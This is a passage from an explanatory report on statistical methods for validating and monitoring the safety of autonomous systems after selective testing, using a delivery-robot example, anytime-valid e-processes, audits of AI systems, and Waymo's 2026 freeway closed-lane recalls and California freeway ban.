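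León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, tested one-sided bounds built on this correction. They simulated trials with the same kinds of patients as the breast cancer trial and planted a subgroup in each that responded worse to the treatment. The subgroup made up 12.4% or 31% of patients, and the treatment left its risk unchanged or multiplied it by 1.5 or 1.75. They simulated 2,000 trials for each of the 18 combinations of subgroup size, treatment effect and trial size (500, 1,000 or 1,500 patients). They then searched for the subgroup with three methods and counted how often a nominal 95% bound held for whichever subgroup the search picked.

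Without correction, intervals that should have covered the true value 95% of the time did so 14.4% to 88.8% of the time, depending on the setting. Coverage was lowest in small trials where the treatment did not harm the subgroup and the apparent harm was due to chance. With the correction, coverage ranged from 82.5% to 97.4%.

The lowest corrected figures all came from one search method, DINA. The corrected figures for the other two methods were between 0.929 and 0.974. DINA uses the patients' outcomes to choose which subgroups to consider, but the correction treats those subgroups as fixed, so it can't account for chance in how they were chosen. Envelope developers take the same risk if they look at the failures before deciding which conditions to record.

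In the real trial of 686 patients, the treatment reduced the rate of recurrence or death by about 30% overall. One search found 75 patients in whom it seemed to more than double that rate, with a ratio of 2.22. After correction, the ratio was 1.28 with a lower bound of 0.63, so the treatment might have helped them.

León and Anderson also calculated bounds for the patients outside the selected subgroup, which are more relevant to a developer who drops the bad conditions and keeps the rest. These patients' results look too good once the search has removed an unlucky group, but the distortion was smaller than in the selected subgroup because most of the patients remained. Interval coverage was 0.827 to 0.965 without correction and 0.903 to 0.956 with it. A company that drops one of 20 districts therefore has less to correct than one that keeps only five.

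The corrected interval estimates the effect that the trial's standard analysis would find, with unlimited data, among all patients who fit the selected definition. The equivalent for an envelope is the true failure rate in whichever envelope the developer chose, which is what a safety case needs. The interval does not estimate the effect in the "true" subgroup that the search was trying to find. It also doesn't show that the chosen definition correctly explains the difference, or that the search should have selected a subgroup at all. In a simulation where the treatment harmed no subgroup, the three searches still reported a harmful one in 66%, 70% and 98% of trials.

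The theory behind resampling guarantees 95% interval coverage in large samples when one candidate clearly beats the rest, but not when several are nearly tied, which is when luck matters most. Resampling also can't show how lucky a district was if it had no failures in 100 runs, because it will still have none however the company reweights those runs. The union bound is a better choice for rare failures.

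### The Bayesian objection

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the usual corrections, such as the union bound, adjust the wrong thing. These corrections widen the interval around each estimate but leave the estimate itself unchanged. Gelman and his coauthors would rather pull the estimates toward one another. If 20 districts are similar, the results from 19 of them are evidence about the twentieth, so an unusually good result there is probably an overestimate.

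Their tool is a multilevel model, which estimates how much the districts really differ and pulls each result towards the average accordingly. This is partial pooling. In its simplest form:

estimate = w × the district's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate, where w = V / (V + S)

V is the variance of the true rates between districts, and S is the variance that chance adds to each result. When the districts hardly differ, w is close to 0 and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. As the differences grow, w approaches 1 and the estimates barely move.

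In the uniform city, the 20 counts vary about as much as chance would produce, so V is close to zero. The model correctly estimates a failure rate of about 5% for each of the five lucky districts, which showed 2.4% in the test. In the divided city, V is about 16 and S about 4.6, measured in failures per 100 runs, so w is about 0.78. The ten good districts showed 0.97%, and the model raises the estimate to about 1.9%. This is higher than their true rate of 1.14% because this simple model is designed for one cluster of districts and the city has two.

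According to this view, selection needs no further correction if the multilevel model is right. The estimate for a district already uses all the data, so it doesn't matter whether someone picked that district at random or because it ranked first. Gelman and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations of eight schools with small real differences. Ordinary comparisons produced at least one statistically significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and over a third of the significant differences pointed the wrong way. The multilevel model produced at least one significant difference in 5%.

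This is a good argument for partial pooling, but the developer still has to include all the results it searched through. If the robot company leaves out the other 15 districts and puts only its five lucky ones into the model, the model will move their estimates towards the average of those five, which is 2.4%.

Part of the argument also applies less well to safety. Gelman and colleagues object to guarding against false positives because they rarely believe that a true effect is exactly zero. But a safety test starts from the hypothesis that the failure rate is above a limit, and that hypothesis is often true. Gelman and colleagues also accept that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model", and that an ordinary correction may be reasonable when real differences are tiny.

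That burden is heavy when failures are rare, because the data then do little to settle disagreements about the prior, the beliefs someone holds before the test. Suppose an envelope's failure rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and the system completes 200 runs without a failure. A developer and a regulator can both reason correctly from this result and still disagree. If the developer was 90% sure of the lower rate before the test, he now puts the chance of the higher rate at 0.2%. If the regulator was only 10% sure of the lower rate, she puts it at 16%.

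Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous exception. Suppose 19 districts have long records with failure rates near 1%, and the twentieth has ten runs without a failure. The model will estimate about 1% there too. If that district has a tram line that makes the robot fail on 20% of runs, the robot had about an 11% chance of completing all ten. The model's estimates may be good on average across districts, but people who live near the tram line would face a much higher failure rate than it estimates.

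Reliability engineers have tried to rely less on a full prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a prior that misrepresents an assessor's beliefs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with those beliefs. Researchers have already applied this method to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

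Suppose an assessor says only that they are 90% sure the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The most pessimistic prior that fits puts this 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the 1% limit. After n clean runs, the chance that the rate is over the limit is:

0.1 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ)

This falls below 5% after 83 clean runs, far fewer than the 299 that a test without a prior requires. But if the assessor is only 50% sure, it takes 326 clean runs. The method removes any optimism in the parts of the prior that the assessor left open, but the answer still depends heavily on the part they stated.

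After a search, that stated belief also needs a source other than the test results. Engineers may have good grounds for it, such as a workshop test that shows why the robot tips over. But if they are 90% sure because the envelope performed best of 20, they are counting the same runs twice. Partial pooling is useful for choosing an envelope and checking whether a good result is plausible, but if it is the main evidence for a safety claim, the developer and the regulator need to agree on the prior before they see the results. Otherwise the developer should report a bound that doesn't depend on a prior.

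### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New runs are affordable | Fresh test of the fixed envelope | Takes time and money |
| Known list of candidates, few or no failures | Union bound | Too cautious when candidates overlap or really differ |
| Nested envelopes with one limit to set | Fixed-sequence testing | One unlucky result near the start ends the test |
| System abstains below a confidence threshold | Learn then Test, usually in a fixed order | Needs a list of thresholds drawn up without the calibration results |
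| Many failures in the data and a fixed list of subgroups | Resampling correction | No guarantee when candidates are nearly tied |
| Many similar conditions and an agreed prior | Partial pooling | Can hide one dangerous condition among safe ones |
| Little data, but strong engineering grounds for confidence | Conservative Bayesian inference | Depends heavily on the belief the assessor states |
| Nobody can reconstruct the list of candidates | Only a fresh test will do | Without one, the developer has no valid bound to report |

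## Testing in stages and after deployment

A fresh test takes weeks, and a company that has paid for one will want to see the results before it ends. The robot company's registered plan allows a pass only after all 2,000 runs, because an ordinary 95% bound is valid only when it is checked once, at a time chosen in advance. If the company can keep checking and stop as soon as the bound is low enough, it can pass by waiting for a chance run of good results.

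Suppose the robot's true failure rate is exactly 1% and the company wants to show that it is lower. A single test of 299 runs would wrongly pass this robot about 5% of the time. If the company instead recalculates the bound after every run, the robot passes if it has no failures in the first 299 runs, at most one in the first 473, at most two in the first 628, or at most three in the first 773, and so on. The chance of a wrong pass is about 11% by run 773 and 17% by run 2,000. It keeps rising slowly, and with unlimited runs the robot is certain to pass. A robot with a failure rate well above 1% isn't certain to pass, but recalculating after every run improves its chances too.

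Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the same problem with an ordinary 90% bound. At any single check, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as it should be. When they recalculated it after each new result, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

### Planned looks and Wald's test

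A company that wants only a few early looks can divide its 5% error allowance among them, which statisticians call alpha spending. With two looks at 2.5% each, the first requires 368 clean runs instead of 299. A second look after 1,000 runs would allow three failures, compared with four if it were the only look. Methods used in drug trials waste less of the allowance because they account for the results that successive looks share.

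Dividing the allowance works badly when the number of looks has no limit, because the shares have to keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave each look half the share of the one before, and the bound stopped tightening as data came in. Shares that shrank more slowly worked better but still gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

Abraham Wald published such a method in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific failure rates, such as 1% and 0.2%. After each run, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at 0.2% than at 1%. The robot passes if this ratio rises above a high threshold and fails if it drops below a low one. Between the two, testing continues. If the company accepts a 5% risk of passing a 1% robot and a 10% risk of failing a 0.2% robot, the thresholds are about 18 and 0.1.

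### E-processes

An e-process generalises Wald's ratio. It is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid whenever one stops collecting data.

One way to understand it is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and, before each run, bets that the robot is safer than the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no profit on average, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible if the bets make no profit on average. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for any stopping rule, including one the company makes up along the way.

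Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 1%, and the company bets on 0.2%. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1

At any higher rate the average is below 1, so the bets lose money. After n runs with k failures, the evidence is:

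E = (0.998/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × 0.2ᵏ

The company can reject the hypothesis when E reaches 20, which takes 373 runs if none fail. Each failure divides E by five, and the robot needs about 200 more successes to make up for it.

| Failures | Runs in a fixed test planned for that number | Runs with the e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about a quarter more runs, but the company doesn't have to guess the number of failures beforehand. If it plans a clean test of 299 runs and the robot fails on run 150, the test is over. With the e-process, testing can continue and the robot may still pass at run 574. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.2% would need about 620 runs on average to pass. If the money runs out when the evidence is only 8, the company can still report that result, since a robot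 with a 1% failure rate has at most a one in eight chance of ever reaching 8.

The company must choose its bet before the run it applies to, and a poor choice wastes data. If it bets on 0.2% and the robot's true rate is 0.5%, the evidence hardly grows on average, even though that rate is well below the limit. A bet on 0.5% would suit that robot better, but the evidence would take 595 clean runs to reach 20. The company can also put half its stake on each bet and add the results, in which case the evidence reaches 20 after 429 clean runs.

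Even though the company can stop at any time, it has to draw each run at random from the whole envelope. The guarantee assumes that an unsafe robot has at least a 1% chance of failing on every run, whatever happened before. If the company starts with the easiest streets and stops when the evidence reaches 20, it has tested only those streets. At 250 runs a week, 373 runs take only about ten days, so the plan should also set a minimum duration if the claim covers all weather.

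Developers may also want to know how likely the system is to fail in some way that testers haven't seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses related methods to put an upper bound on that probability. The bound holds no matter when the developer decides to stop testing and release the system.

### Widening an envelope in steps

Suppose the robot passes its test and the company launches it in the ten districts, on routes with no kerb above 10 cm. The company then wants to add low-kerb streets in the other ten districts, then paths through parks, then heavier parcels. It needs a separate claim for each addition, because good results from the old envelope can hide bad results from the new part.

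For example, say the robot failed ten times in 2,000 runs in the old districts and ten times in 200 runs in the new ones. The combined total is 20 failures in 2,200 runs, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.3%, within the company's 2% limit. But the robot failed on 5% of its runs in the new districts.

The company also needs an error budget for the whole series of steps. If it tests each step on new runs and permanently stops widening the envelope at the first step that doesn't pass, it can use the full 5% at every step, as in fixed-sequence testing. Few companies would accept that rule. If the company wants the option to abandon the parks and try heavier parcels instead, or to repair the robot and try again, it has to divide the 5% among the attempts. For five attempts it could allow 1% each, which raises the required evidence from 20 to 100 and the number of clean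 runs from 373 to 573. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will make, it can start at 2.5% and halve the allowance each time. The first attempt then needs 459 clean runs, and each later attempt needs about 86 more than the previous one.

These runs take place among real pedestrians, so the company should begin with few deliveries and an attendant beside each robot. It can then send out a few robots unattended before it opens the area fully. An attendant may prevent accidents just by walking alongside, so attended runs can't fully support a claim about unattended ones.

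The plan should also include a rule for going back. Any injury should end the step at once. For lesser failures, the company can run a second e-process in the opposite direction, testing the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1% against a bet on 5%. Each failure now multiplies the evidence by five, and each success multiplies it by about 0.96. The evidence reaches 20 if the third failure comes within 47 runs or the fourth within 87. A robot with a true failure rate of 5% would trigger this rule within about 110 runs on average, and a robot at 1% would have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it.

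### Narrowing after a failure

Sometimes the company will want to remove only part of a new area. Suppose the robot fails five times in 600 runs in the new districts, and four of those failures happen in its 20 runs to school gates. The evidence that its failure rate is below 1% is then about 0.04. If the company excludes school gates and recalculates from the other 580 runs, the evidence rises to 21, which would pass at the 5% level.

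The company should stop delivering to school gates immediately, but it can't carry over the evidence value of 21 to the narrowed area. That area is a new envelope defined after seeing results, so its evidence has to restart at 1 and grow on new runs. The company has to limit exposure until the new envelope passes, and the new attempt uses up more of the error budget.

If the company instead returns to the previous step, its tests of that envelope still support its earlier claim, because it defined and tested the envelope before the school-gate failures. It should still check whether the cause of those failures also exists within the earlier envelope. If children crowding round the robot confused its sensors, the same thing could happen outside a cinema in the old districts.

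### Evidence across software versions

A failure rate belongs to one version of the software, so by default the evidence starts over after an update. If the company continues an e-process through an update, the total can be misleading. Suppose version 4.2 completes 370 clean runs and version 4.3 completes three. The evidence reaches 20, but this shows only that the failure rate was below 1% for at least some of the runs. Nearly all of that evidence comes from version 4.2, and version 4.3 could be much worse.

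A full test of every update is expensive, so developers would rather show that the new version is about as good as the old one. But small declines can add up across updates. If a developer accepts any update that adds no more than half a percentage point to the failure rate, four updates that each add a quarter of a point will all qualify, and together they will raise the rate from 1% to 2%. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

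*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated successive updates to diagnostic software, after the FDA proposed letting makers deploy updates under a procedure agreed in advance. It measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next.

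When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it required each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version, both measures stayed at about 78%.

Comparing each update only with the original can let through updates that are worse than versions already approved. This happened in another simulation, where the proposed versions first improved a lot and then alternately got worse and better. Both measures ended at about 75% when the regulator compared updates only with the weak original, and at about 80% when it compared them with every approved version. Comparing only with the last version also worked well here, so bio-creep depends on what developers propose.

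The stricter policies use fixed-sequence testing to compare a new version with the approved ones, starting with the oldest. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any stretch of 15 rounds. Each test uses some of this allowance, which the developer gets back once the test falls outside the most recent 15 rounds. Returning the allowance keeps it from shrinking until almost nothing could pass, but it also means that the guarantee covers each stretch of 15 rounds rather than the product's whole life.

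The policies slow good updates a little. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the simulation was about 76% with the stricter policies and 77% with the simple comparison to the last version. More seriously, the policies assume a stable population. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing over time, one of the stricter policies did worse on average than never updating at all. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that such methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same throughout.

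A safety case should therefore compare an update with every earlier approved version and with the fixed limit, which is 2% for the robot. The fixed limit keeps the robot from becoming unacceptable, and the comparisons with earlier versions keep a series of small losses from using up the margin below that limit.

### Audits that choose their next test

An auditor looking for a district where an AI system is dangerous despite a good average will test more where the first results look bad, but ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when early results determine where to test next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to make this kind of search statistically valid.

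The audit tests two competing hypotheses. The first, the "model's null", is that the system meets a performance threshold in every subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of cases. If the auditor rejects it, the auditor concludes that the system has a failing subgroup. The second, the "auditor's null", is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing subgroup within a set budget of tests. If the auditor rejects it, the system passes the audit. The audit ends when the evidence against either hypothesis reaches 20. Because the hypotheses can't both be true, the auditor can use the full 5% error allowance for each test, and the overall chance of a wrong conclusion is still at most 5%, however the auditor chooses cases or decides when to stop.

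Finding a serious fault can take very few cases. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the system is right only 40% of the time in some subgroup. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.6/0.15, or four, so three in a row multiply it by 64. Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor has used up the budget, because the auditor might still find a fault.

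In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor that was told where the weakness was could prove it with about 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that had to find it needed more, but those that adapted their search did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

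The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness. These passes were statistically correct, because they rejected only the hypothesis that this particular auditor would find a fault. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor is certain to find any fault that exists, given enough tests. A developer should therefore report who searched, how and with what budget. It can also test the auditor on a version with a known fault.

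### Monitoring a deployed system

After launch, the company can use similar methods to check whether the robot is still as safe as it was in testing. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the company calculates an upper bound on the failure rate from the test data and chooses a tolerance. As new results arrive, it updates a lower bound on the failure rate in service, using a method that allows continuous checking. It raises an alarm when this lower bound is higher than the test bound plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

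This monitor raises no alarm over changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a program that reads handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags across others and moved the digits sideways in a third set. Only moving the digits consistently made the program perform worse, even though it looks like the mildest change to a person. A monitor that responded to any visible change would also have raised alarms over the blur and the zigzags.

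The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. Before launch, the company had to prove that the robot was safe, but this kind of monitor lets the robot keep operating until the data prove that it is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 2% and the true failure rate rises to 3%. Even an e-process that bets on exactly 3% would take about 1,400 runs on average to reach 20, and the robot would have failed more than 40 times by then. If the rate rose to 6%, an e-process that bets on 6% would take only about 130 runs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that its own method also detects more harmful changes sooner.

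The company can act on less evidence, for example by sending attendants out again when the evidence reaches 4 and suspending service at 20. It should also repeat the original test at regular intervals on a random sample of recent deliveries, which puts the burden of proof back on the company.

A monitor that averages over the whole period since launch also reacts slowly to a sudden change. If the robot fails on 1% of its first 10,000 deliveries and then on 5%, the average doesn't pass 2% until the robot has made another 3,333 deliveries, with about 167 failures. Change-detection methods avoid this by starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when the evidence from any one test, or from all of them added together, is strong enough. Their guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually happen. A 5% setting ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is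 at least 20 steps, which is 20 months for a monthly check.

### Late and missing failure reports

All these methods require a record of which runs failed. During the test, attendants noted every failure, but after launch the company may hear of one only if somebody complains. If people report half the failures, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%. The company could estimate how many failures it is missing by sending attendants with a small random sample of deliveries.

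Developers can also use another AI system to judge the cases that nobody has checked. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines these machine judgements with a few human ones, using the human judgements to correct the machine's errors. The false-alarm guarantee then holds however inaccurate the machine judge is. The paper tests the method on a language model that answers questions, with one human-checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step. The error rate crossed the limit at step 280. On average, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the human-checked answers alone. With a better machine judge, the average fell to about step 450, which was still about 170 steps after the error rate crossed the limit.

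Outcomes may also arrive late. Solozobov (2026) calls the wait a "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In card fraud it can last weeks, until customers notice charges they didn't make. Developers often monitor the inputs during the wait. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days using about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring without outcomes detected changes in the inputs every time, but missed cases where the inputs looked the same and their relation to fraud had changed. Similarly, if the delivery robot's wheels wore smooth, the streets and orders would look normal while the robot slipped on kerbs it used to climb.

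Unequal reporting delays also bias the results. A successful delivery is recorded within minutes, but a customer may take two weeks to report a damaged parcel, so the latest results look too good. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) explains that most anytime-valid methods assume results arrive in a fixed order, which unequal delays can disrupt. The company can avoid this by counting every delivery, good or bad, exactly two weeks after it takes place. The monitor then runs two weeks behind, so injuries need a separate, faster reporting channel.

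The company can monitor some warning signs without waiting for failures. The 10 cm kerb limit assumes that the camera misjudges a kerb's height by no more than 2 cm, which the company can check every day with a ruler. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes tests for systems that estimate their own uncertainty, including an e-process for use during operation. The tests can allow errors too small to matter. They can also reject a system that is too confident while accepting one that is too cautious, which suits this case because unnecessary caution near a kerb wastes time but doesn't tip the robot over.

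### Changing conditions and false alarms

When the failure rate rises, the company has to find out whether the robot is getting worse or the work is getting harder. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, makes a similar distinction for software that predicts which homeowners will repay a mortgage early. More people repay early when interest rates fall, but the software may still rank them as well as before. Xu therefore monitors the number of early repayments separately from the link between the software's scores and who repays.

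Xu fixed the periods, tolerance and hypotheses before downloading the loan records and held back the data from 2016 onwards. On that data, the monitor for numbers raised an alarm for both versions of the software. A test for any change in the link also raised an alarm for each version, but a test of whether the link had fallen below a set limit raised none. A developer therefore has to decide whether to be alerted to any change or only to harmful ones.

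For text and images, it is hard to know in advance what kind of change to look for. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor update what it looks for as data arrive, as long as the choice for each case is fixed before that case is examined. On three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate. They detect differences from a reference sample, which may be harmless, so an alarm should prompt people to check for failures.

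The guarantees behind all these alarms depend on assumptions that real data can break. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor on software that forecasts quantities such as electricity use and weather. The monitor's guarantee requires that the order of the forecast errors carry no information. On artificial data that met this condition, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On unaltered real data, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would allow only about seven. The real data may have contained genuine changes, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no change when the software adjusted itself in response to its own errors.

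The robot's failures probably aren't independent either, since a wet week causes several at once. Before relying on a monitor, the company should run it on records from a period when it knows the robot worked well and count the alarms.

The robot company should also plan how it will respond to an alarm. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm automatically made the software adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept it adapting so aggressively that its peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. The company's response should do little harm if the alarm is false. Sending attendants out again costs money, but an automatic software update would replace tested software with an untested version.

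## Evidence from driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, restricted its freeway driving three times in 2026 because its cars kept entering lanes closed for construction. Each restriction narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) after a failure. Waymo lifted the first two restrictions, and the failures recurred. US law requires companies to report safety defects, so outsiders can follow much of what happened.

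### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Waymo reported the first failures to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

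On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones beside their lane into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reported that the halt covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It also quoted a Bay Area passenger who said that a Waymo had broken through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

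In the April failures the cars missed signs on ramps, while in May they crossed a line of cones from the next lane. A repair that completely fixed the first problem could therefore leave the second. Repairs made after a failure commonly have this weakness, because engineers know most about the failures they have already seen.

Waymo started installing new software on June 16 and began reopening freeways on June 25. The software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones, its handling of planned closures, and the help remote staff can give.

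The failures resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 6, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, which quotes the new recall filing.

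Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates those three entries to November 5, which would put them before the update, so they would not show whether it worked. The later date is more likely because it comes from the company's filing. It also fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which said on November 17 that the entries happened the previous week on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

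California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the state's driverless cars, barred Waymo's from freeways on November 11. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED in a statement that these operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He also cited a Waymo that seemed to try to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. He said both incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May failures.

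Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles while still working on a remedy.

The freeway envelope seems to have grown between the halts. The five areas included Austin, which was not among the four that SFist listed in May. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because no other Waymo system could then drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations. Test results from June would not have covered a new city or a new system.

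### The evidence for reopening

The first version of Waymo's recall filing, submitted on June 17, described the remedy in one sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The July 2 version explains what the new software does. Neither version gives test results, so a reader can't tell how many freeway closures the new software encountered before June 25, how many it handled badly, what result would have kept Waymo's cars off freeways, or whether anyone set that threshold beforehand.

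Waymo may have had good evidence. Its Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on the recall a week later. But outsiders can't judge that evidence from the filing, and the form doesn't require it. It has headings for the defect, the remedy, the difference between the old and new components, and the schedule. Those details are enough when a mechanic replaces a cracked brake hose with a sound one, but new software may have the same fault as the old.

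Replaying the seven May failures in simulation can't validate the reopened envelope. New software would pass that test if it stayed out of all seven lanes, but engineers used those cases to design the repair, which makes them selection data.

Nine days passed between the new software and the reopening. That isn't necessarily too short, since a large fleet with specialists at the wheel could encounter many closures in that time. But it could still miss whole kinds of closure, such as winter roadworks or a layout that one contractor uses in one city.

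Waymo must now give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Neither ABC News nor Potter reports how much evidence would be sufficient, and Potter adds that the DMV has given no timeline.

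The ban still allows Waymo to collect such evidence. It applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In a convincing test, someone outside the company could choose planned closures at random. Waymo would freeze the software, drive past each closure, and count a failure whenever a car entered the closed lane or the specialist had to stop it from doing so.

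As with the delivery robot, 299 closures without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 1%, with a 5% risk of a wrong pass. The DMV has reason to ask for more, because several of Waymo's repairs didn't last. If the DMV allowed only a 1% risk, Waymo would need 459 closures without a failure. Even then, a failure rate of just under 1% might be too high for a fleet that encounters closures every night.

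Each closure should count once, however many cars pass it. All the cars of one generation run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout, the next probably will too. The accounts of the two recalls include at least 24 closed-lane incidents, 15 of which happened on three days.

### An average of 10,000 construction zones a day

When Waymo halted freeway driving in May, it said that its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", SFist reported. At that volume, seven failures in a day are a failure rate of about 0.07%. But Waymo's figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, where a construction zone may be a few cones around a manhole and traffic may be moving at 20 mph.

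The table shows what the same day could have looked like, depending on how many of the 10,000 encounters involved closed freeway lanes. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the seven cars were the only failures that day.

| Encounters with closed freeway lanes | Failure rate there | Failure rate across all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

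The overall rate is the same in every row, so it can't show whether freeway closures were a minor problem or a serious one. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many freeway closures its cars encountered. That number would also show whether the June repair helped. Eleven incidents in 40 days of autumn could mean a higher or lower failure rate than in spring, depending on how much freeway driving the fleet did and how many closures it encountered.

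Waymo told ABC News in response to the ban that the incidents the DMV had flagged involved no injuries or collisions, and that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. It described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, across all its driverless miles.

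None of the eleven incidents ended in a collision, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, the 95% upper bound on that chance would be about 24%. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed also endangers road workers, who have no say in the company's test. The DMV's order concerns that danger, so the agency didn't need to wait for a crash before issuing it.

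The crash comparison covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so Waymo could be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle closed freeway lanes badly. The comparison can therefore support a claim about the service as a whole, but not a decision to reopen one part of it. As long as Waymo keeps counting miles and crashes from conditions it later drops, the comparison does avoid one fault of a post-hoc envelope, because it leaves out no results after the fact.

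### School buses and flooded roads

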